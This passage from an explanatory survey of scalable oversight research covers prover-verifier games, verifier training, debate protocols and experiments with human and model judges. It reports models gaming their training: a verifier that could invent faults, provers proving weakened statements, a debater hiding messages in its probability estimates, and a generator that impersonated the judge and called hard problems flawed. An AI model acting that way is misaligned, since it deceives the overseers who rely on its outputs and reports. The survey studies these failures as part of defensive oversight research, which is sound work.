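Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' legible model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. It is a further drawback of demanding evidence, because the system produces fewer good answers even before the check rejects some of them.

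Newer models show a similar but milder tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the first part of a large model's written reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 openly available large models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can do well at both. The comparison covers only problems that all the large models solved, and it provides little evidence about how easily a reader would notice a wrong solution.

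### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The tax may arise because the model must find the answer and justify it in the same steps, and the steps that help it think may not help a reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving these tasks to separate models, and Kim and Lee did so. They trained a *solver* only to be correct and then froze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

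The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 grade-school problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In Kim and Lee's own version of the older game, one model did both jobs and was right 22.3% of the time.

These figures show that translation did not spoil the answers, but not that it made them easier to check, because a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also have scored 57.0%. The translations did become shorter and better organised, and in the second round the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier, which suggests some progress on checking. But Kim and Lee did not test human readers, and their models were small (7 billion parameters for the solver and 1.5 billion for the verifier).

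The comparison with 22.3% may also exaggerate the benefit of a second model. The prover in the older game had to start writing its proof without thinking first, which Kim and Lee mention as another possible cause of the tax. If this is the main cause, a single model that reasons privately and then writes a clean justification might do as well as two models.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and on those a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets more reward the more convincing it makes that answer. Kim and Lee changed this in their experiments so that a very convincing translation of a wrong answer loses reward. They could do this only because they knew the correct answers.

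For the refund change, a translator would give the engineers an explanation written for them, which might have little to do with how the coding agent arrived at the code. That is acceptable if they only want to know whether the code is right, but they would not learn from the explanation why the agent had edited an unrelated file.

### Graders that invent faults

An answer key can show whether a final answer is correct, but not whether a proof is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for written proofs. The researchers gathered 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and grade it, and it received a higher reward the closer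 its grade was to the mathematicians'.

This reward had a loophole. If a proof fails because it divides by zero in step 6, the verifier could grade it 0, report a nonexistent error in step 2, and still earn the full reward. It could therefore learn to invent faults. To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's lists of faults, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing a fault earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier was used to measure that rise, so part of it may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly,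 rather than better analyses.

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to grade its own work, it tended to rate a proof as correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They therefore trained it to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's grade counts for 0.76 of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 0.24. If the meta-verifier finds no problems, the rewards are as follows.

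| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's grade for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns more reward for admitting a known fault in its proof than for hiding it, and the most for repairing it. But the model is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a minor error and grades the proof 1, a model that reports the error and grades its own proof 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while one that does not report it earns 1.

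For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs, ran 64 analyses on each and revised the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds of revision. Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six, with partial credit for a fifth, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

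The system places a burden on both the prover, which must write out a full proof, and the verifier, which must look for flaws. A proof passes if 64 searches find none. The system's reliability therefore depends on how well the verifier searches, and models without special training were still poor at this in mid-2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had graded. These proofs were harder to judge than usual because Kong and colleagues had chosen ones on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, or 55.8% counting only rejections made for the right reasons. The meta-verifier addresses the problem of rejections made for the wrong reasons.

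They also trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding it for sound reasons. It accepts a proof only if it approves the proof in all eight separate passes. On a different set of proofs, its verdicts scored 82.1 on a 100-point scale that combines both kinds of error, well above GPT-5.5. Extra passes help only with faults that the verifier detects some of the time.

The prover can also create a specification gap by proving something other than what it was asked to prove. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attacking open mathematical problems, reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption or weakened the conclusion, then gave a plausible proof of the altered statement. A verifier that looks only for bad steps would pass such a proof. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal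 was meant to reward.

### Where the correct answers come from

All of these methods start from work that someone already knows to be right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key, and Shao and colleagues needed mathematicians. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains models to check themselves, but its labels still come from reference solutions. But overseers most need evidence where no one has the answer, and Kirchner and colleagues expected their method to be less useful there. They hoped that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would stay legible in others, but they could not test this because they used only one set of problems.

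For software, researchers can create the labels by planting bugs in working code. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming exercises with working solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one solution for each, typically by changing about seven characters. They ran test cases to confirm that the altered programs failed. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Letting the verifier question the prover over several rounds raised its accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may come from a weak baseline, since a change in the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate. The payment company could similarly plant double-refund bugs in old code. These would have to resemble the faults its agent really makes, and the company may not know what those look like.

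Shao and colleagues gradually replaced their mathematicians with automated grading. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. Unclear cases were dropped or went to experts. The procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. However, if every analysis misses a fault, the proof enters the training data labelled as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept that fault.

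Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained models without labelled data. The usual method is to have the model solve each problem many times and treat the most common answer as the correct label. They found that this leads to a *consensus trap*, in which the model learns to agree with itself, its answers become less varied, and it grows confident in its mistakes. In their method, the same model also learns to act as a verifier, by distinguishing solutions that reach the most common answer from those that reach the rarest. The method then drops any problem where the verifier rejects most of the solutions behind the most common answer. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% during training, while with majority voting alone it stayed at around 70%.

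So known answers are not strictly necessary, at least for mathematics problems with a single final answer. But about one label in eight was still wrong. Unlike the older games, the method also has no sneaky prover searching for what the verifier overlooks, so it has not been tested against deliberate attempts to mislead the verifier.

A formal checker can also replace the answer key. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), an automated logic solver supplies the training signal for reasoning written in ordinary language. The share of the reasoning that passed the check rose by the same amount when three other checkers replaced the original, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of one program. This approach needs no known answers, but someone must be able to translate the problems into formal logic, and a learned verifier is most useful when nobody can.

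## How debate divides the burden between two systems

For many claims, nobody can write a formal checker or supply an answer key, but a second AI system may still find the mistakes. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), a prover makes a claim and supports it. An opponent of similar ability looks for a fault in that support, and a human judge decides only the point they disagree on. Training rewards each system for winning. This splits the burden of production, because the prover must give reasons for its claim and the claim stands unless the opponent raises a specific objection.

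### Following one disputed branch

The prover supports a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones that together imply it. The opponent disputes one of these, the prover breaks that one down in turn, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge. For the refund change, the tree of subclaims might look like this:

- The new code never pays a refund twice. (disputed)
  - Every refund request gets its own number.
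  - The code never pays the same number twice.
  - A retry after a timeout keeps the original number. (disputed)
    - The retry function passes the number to the payment library.
    - The payment library sends the number on unchanged. (disputed)
  - No other part of the system can send refunds.

The prover defends the last disputed claim by citing the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the live system runs an older version, which the documentation does not cover. An engineer can check the version in a minute without reading any of the 30,000 lines of code. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a code review that ends in much the same way.

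The judge can rely on the result because, if the main claim is false, at least one of the subclaims that imply it must be false too. The opponent picks that one, and the same holds at the next level, so the debate ends at a small false claim that the judge can reject. If the main claim is true and the prover breaks it down honestly, every branch ends in a true claim. With ten subclaims for each claim and six levels, the judge looks at only one of the million claims at the bottom of the tree.

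In principle, a judge with limited computing time can correctly decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with limited memory, by judging a debate between two systems with unlimited time (the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE). Interactive proofs with one prover can handle the same class, but only the debate result still holds when some steps depend on human judgment.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why debate can settle extremely long computations. Suppose the prover claims that a program answers yes after 2³⁰⁰ steps. The prover writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, a short record because the memory is limited. If the claim is false, at least one half of the run does not go as the prover says, and the opponent names that half. They repeat the process on that half, and after 300 rounds a single step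 remains, which the judge checks.

However, the opponent may have to work through 2²⁹⁹ steps to identify the false half, and no real system can do that. For real systems, Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system that lies will usually lose, and training both systems to win should make them honest. Chen and colleagues point out that the assumption may or may not hold in a particular setting. Where it fails, the opponent misses the fault, and the false claim stands unrefuted.

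### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes the need for unlimited computing power. The prover writes out the entire computation, including every answer it expects from a human. The opponent either accepts it or points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find the wrong step by repeating the work.

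The protocol is *doubly efficient* in much the same sense as the one-prover proofs. The debaters' computing time is limited to a fixed power of the problem's size, and the judge answers far fewer questions than the computation contains. If humans always give the same answer to the same question, the judge needs to answer only one question per debate.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version of the protocol that allows for the fact that human answers often vary. At each step, the prover estimates the probability that a person would say yes, such as the chance that a lawyer would approve a certain clause. The two systems jointly generate a random number that turns the estimate into a recorded answer, so neither can control the outcome. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and dispute the estimate. The judge then asks people that question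 many times and compares the share of yes answers with the estimate.

The number of repetitions does not depend on the length of the computation, but it grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how far the final result can move when the individual answers shift slightly. Even for *K* = 1, the value when the result is just one person's answer, the formula gives millions of repetitions, so the number of human judgments can be large even though it is constant. The proof may use larger constants than necessary.

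The prover can make small errors in its estimates without losing the debate. Holland and colleagues show that it can exploit this by altering its estimates very slightly to pass the judge information about a matter outside the debate. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. The prover writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the opponent gives the position of one that it says is wrong. For a million operations, the position takes 20 bits. The judge reads those and three more, the disputed result and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They also proved that the judge can't read far fewer bits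 than this if the answer depends on every bit of the input.

These figures suggest that the judge needs little reading time, but they don't measure human judgment. Most of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, and checking an elementary operation takes no expertise. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many questions a judge would have to answer if the steps involved human values.

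The main burden of doubly-efficient debate falls on the prover. For the refund change, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In the tree with ten subclaims per claim and six levels, it would have to write out all one million claims at the bottom instead of the few along one branch.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

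Following one branch avoids that work, but it gives a dishonest prover a way to win. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments. Suppose the coding agent argues in 100 steps that the refund code is safe. Every step looks plausible, but one is false, and neither the agent nor its opponent can tell which. The opponent has to dispute a particular step, so it guesses. In 99 cases out of 100 it picks a true step, and the judge rules for the agent.

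An opponent can be certain that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the false step in the argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The prover claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both systems can run the quick test and know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to identify which.

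The opponent can then only assert that there is a mistake somewhere, which the judge can't check. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody locates a flaw, obfuscated arguments win almost every time, but if it rejects them all, honest 100-step arguments lose too because they look the same. Otherwise the engineers, as overseers, have to do the searching that debate was meant to move to the opponent, and they would need to check 95 of the 100 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

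### Estimating where the mistake might be

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025, the opponent is an *estimator* that only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true. It no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward that is larger the more the estimator agrees with it.
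2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program draws a set of answers at random from these probabilities and works out whether they would make the claim true. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
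5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains the estimator loses, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose the earlier false argument of 100 steps takes place in a single round. The estimator predicts that the main claim is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. It therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. The prover then picks a step and claims that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the person finds the step true and the prover gains 0.01. In the remaining case, the step is false and the prover loses 0.99. The prover's average gain is zero, so the obfuscated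 argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw. The prover again has to produce evidence that withstands checking, and it loses by default if it can't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this against any prover by choosing probabilities that this prover cannot tell apart from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. With 100 subclaims in one round, the factor would be far too large to be feasible, so in practice the prover would have to split its argument into small groups of subclaims over several rounds.

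But the estimator can treat an honest argument the same way. Suppose all 100 steps are true. The estimator can still call the main claim false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.01 on each step, so the prover gains only 0.01 for proving a step's estimate wrong. Unless the stakes on each step are at least 100 times those on the main claim, the estimator gains by calling a true claim false.

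The *stability* condition rules out such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can shift the probability of the claim by at most ρ × ε. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. For the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, ρ is only 4 if two thirds of them did. To reverse that majority, the estimator would have to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies, which means an error of 0.25 on a typical favourable study. The designers choose a value of ρ in advance and multiply the stakes by it in every round. If the prover's argument is at least that stable, the prover gains more when the estimator is finally caught than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

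The protocol needs stability to be useful (complete), because an honest prover may lose without it. Safety (soundness) does not depend on stability, since the estimator's strategy against a false argument works whether or not the argument is stable.

The original version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim separately. The corrected guarantee is still an average over many questions, so honesty is the best strategy overall, but the wrong side may win a particular debate.

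It also depends on the order of play. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier has to commit to its strategy first, but here the prover does, because the estimator's probabilities depend on what that prover can detect. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

### Penalising arguments that are too sensitive

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) replaced the probabilities with a simpler procedure. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the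 last one.

Suppose the prover claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and it lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't support the assumption, so the opponent has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie by checking one at random. If the prover instead lists 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper would overturn the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50. In that case, the opponent can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

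This measure of sensitivity is mathematically the same as ρ, so the protocol handles exactly the problems that prover-estimator debate handles. But its guarantee is stronger because it holds for every question instead of on average, and following the protocol honestly is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The opponent's task is also easier, since it needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which subclaims are false.

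One run of the debate exposes a false main claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and six levels, that is 1 in 4,096, so about 12,000 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Each run can end in a human judgment, so this could require about 12,000 judgments, compared with a million to check the whole tree if each claim has ten subclaims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if the debaters and the judge can only ask people questions. The opponent and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ answers. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how people form their judgments, and it is hard to see what form that knowledge could take.

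The limit matters for the refund change because any argument that simply goes through the code part by part is as sensitive as the chain of 100 steps. Redundancy can help. If three independent safeguards would each stop a duplicate payment, the claim is false only if all three fail, so the opponent can expose the lie by checking any one of them, and ρ is 1. The prover would still have to show that a safeguard covers every refund, which may again take a long chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for precise claims like this one and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

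### When the judge is wrong

All these protocols assume that the person at the bottom of the tree judges correctly. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of the million claims there. The judge is then wrong about 1,000 claims, and a dishonest debater needs to reach only one. A prover can break its argument down so that the judge will believe the false part, and an opponent can steer towards a true claim that the judge will reject. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this problem *judge hacking* in a 2026 paper. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports their argument that a judge's reliability on the worst claims a debater can reach matters more than average accuracy.

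Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. If they share a blind spot, they all err on the cases it covers, and the majority vote is wrong too. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that majority voting would preserve such shared errors.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, proposed changing the debate instead. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The opponent may then alter some of the judge's answers, so the prover can win only with an argument that still holds after the changes. As with stability, the drawback is that an honest prover loses if its case depends on a few particular answers. The assumption may also be too optimistic in practice, because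 an error rate measured on ordinary questions is weak evidence about the unusual ones that a debater might construct. Irving notes that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic regard systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

### Learning what the judge will accept

The theorems about debate mostly describe how two skilled players would argue before a judge whose standards they know. In training, the systems have to learn those standards from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). They argue that AI systems are likely to surpass people through what they have learned about the world, rather than by solving the extremely hard computations in PSPACE. If so, a theory of what the debaters can learn is a more useful guide to what debate can achieve than the result DEBATE = PSPACE.

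In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of questions and receive only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the correct answer. Scoring the opponent by how many debates it loses is a poor objective, because in the worst case it faces an unanswerable argument every time and loses whatever it does. By that standard, an opponent that never objects is as good as any other. They give an example in which such an opponent leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. If losses to unanswerable arguments do not count against the opponent, the expected number of wrong answers in the same example is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

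The better objective can also fail. In another example, opposed debaters that follow it can get half of all questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

A judge's mistakes can do disproportionate damage to learning. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, a large number *k* of wrong labels need not cause many more than *k* mistakes. For debate, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which debaters make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *k* × *d* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. This happens even when the debaters cooperate, so their rivalry is not the cause. On these problems, even if the judge errs in only a small share of debates, the system can be wrong much more often than the judge, and more training need not fix this.

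## What experiments with debate have found

The theorems about debate assume skilled debaters and a judge who can settle the last small claim. Experiments test whether real judges reach correct verdicts more often when they hear an opponent. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for one answer and nobody argues against it, though the judge may be able to question the system. For the refund change, the coding agent would explain why its code is safe, and an engineer would decide from that explanation. The prover produces evidence in both arrangements, so the comparison isolates the effect of the opponent.

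Some experimenters assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. This makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because the judge often hears only the case for the wrong answer. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself.

Before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Most studies used questions about long texts that the judge could not read in full. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with language models as debaters, but these shrank when the judge could also read the text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges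 the full problem, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some early gains came from retrieving hidden evidence rather than from better checking.

### People who read a debate

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared the two arrangements with human judges. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the technology was not viable. Participants chose again after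 either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questioning a single copy that argued for one statement.

The study drew on 507 people in five experiments, but the main comparison rests on 172 of them.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
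| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 out of 100 | 57 and 73 out of 100 |

The rise under debate is statistically significant, but the small fall under consultancy is not. Of the 23 changes of answer in the debate group, 19 were towards the truth. Random changes would also have raised the group's score, because it started below the 50% that guessing would give, but only about 14 of them would have been towards the truth. The nine-point gap between the two final scores is less convincing, since groups of this size could differ by that much through chance.

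Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. An overseer who hears only the prover's side may therefore feel well informed while doing no better than guessing.

Debate also left many mistakes in place. Of the 45 people in the debate group who began with a false belief about the general topic (for example, that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft), 20% chose the right statement before the debate and 44% after it. Combining judgments helped. After the experiment, the researchers grouped participants in threes and took majority votes, which were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

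Language models were less consistent as judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop was not statistically significant. It also did worse after consultancy. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate could add little. That doesn't explain Gemma's result, since Gemma started lower and lost the most. It may have been too weak to evaluate what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote.

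### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when a model judge benefits from debate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids. One model solved each problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, where the judge received the solution and its defence but no critique.

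The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain over consultancy | Verdicts with own checking: consultancy | Verdicts with own checking: debate |
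|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

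In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections itself. These judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once it had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

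Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that gained are also the most capable. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a minimum level of judge ability and report that the same three pairs also gain on mathematics. The size of the effect also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

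These results mean that the judge in a debate still has to do some of the work. If the critic of the refund change reports that the live system runs an older payment library, the engineer has to check the version. An engineer who only notes that the critic seems worried learns little, and may stop looking at the code.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when it read only the opening statements. A single critique therefore provides most of the benefit on such problems without the extra work of rebuttals. But it is very different from protocols that break a disputed claim into smaller and smaller parts, so its success is not evidence that those protocols work, and the uselessness of rebuttals is only weak evidence that they don't.

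### Arguing against one's own belief

Most experiments test debate's central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, by assigning one debater a false statement. But a model that believes the false statement is not lying by defending that statement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured what the models believed. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then argued both sides of these questions, with a weaker model as the judge.

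All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, which fits the assumption, but the judge's own opinions could also explain this. The judge chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it in about 85% of verdicts, so its opinions seem to have mattered a great deal. If the debaters shared those opinions, as models with similar training might, a debater defending its own view would also be telling the judge what it already believed. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure whether the verdicts were right.

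When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing what their writers believed, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. A well-written argument is therefore poor evidence that the system that wrote it believes the conclusion.

Models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own when they were told that the judge's opinions conflicted with theirs. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings. In debates about a proposed solution, the critic necessarily speaks after the prover.

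### Training a model against an opponent

The experiments described so far used models that were already trained. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, and debaters trained this way learn whatever wins. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained to win. Training consultants to be convincing did not make judges more accurate. But the experiment assigned each debater a side, so it couldn't show whether training makes a model's own answers more correct.

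Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model learns from rewards that another model assigns. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the competition mathematics problems by itself and did not change during training. Each debate had four steps.

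1. The model, as *generator*, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, as *critic*, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. With six votes out of eight, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

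Each role may reason before it writes, and neither the judge nor the other role sees that reasoning. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained one version without a critic, which amounts to open consultancy, and another with rewards for matching the true answer.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
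|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect one. The two-point difference is modest and comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method overstates statistical certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

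After the peak, the generator trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. It learned to insert text written as if it came from the judge, and to claim that difficult problems were flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. These tricks may have spread so easily because they work on any problem, whereas mathematical skill has to be learned over many different ones.

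With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its highest level. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point and are left with the model as it is at the end. For them, the benefit of a critic would be larger than the two points in the table.

When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to deceive by giving wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test, and they did not try it on a model that had learned to deceive through training.

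They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. It then became unreliable sooner, and soonest when there was no critic. Letting the generator answer the critique raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training, and with weak judges, than Elasky and colleagues found they did for finished models.

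### Why the critiques had to be short

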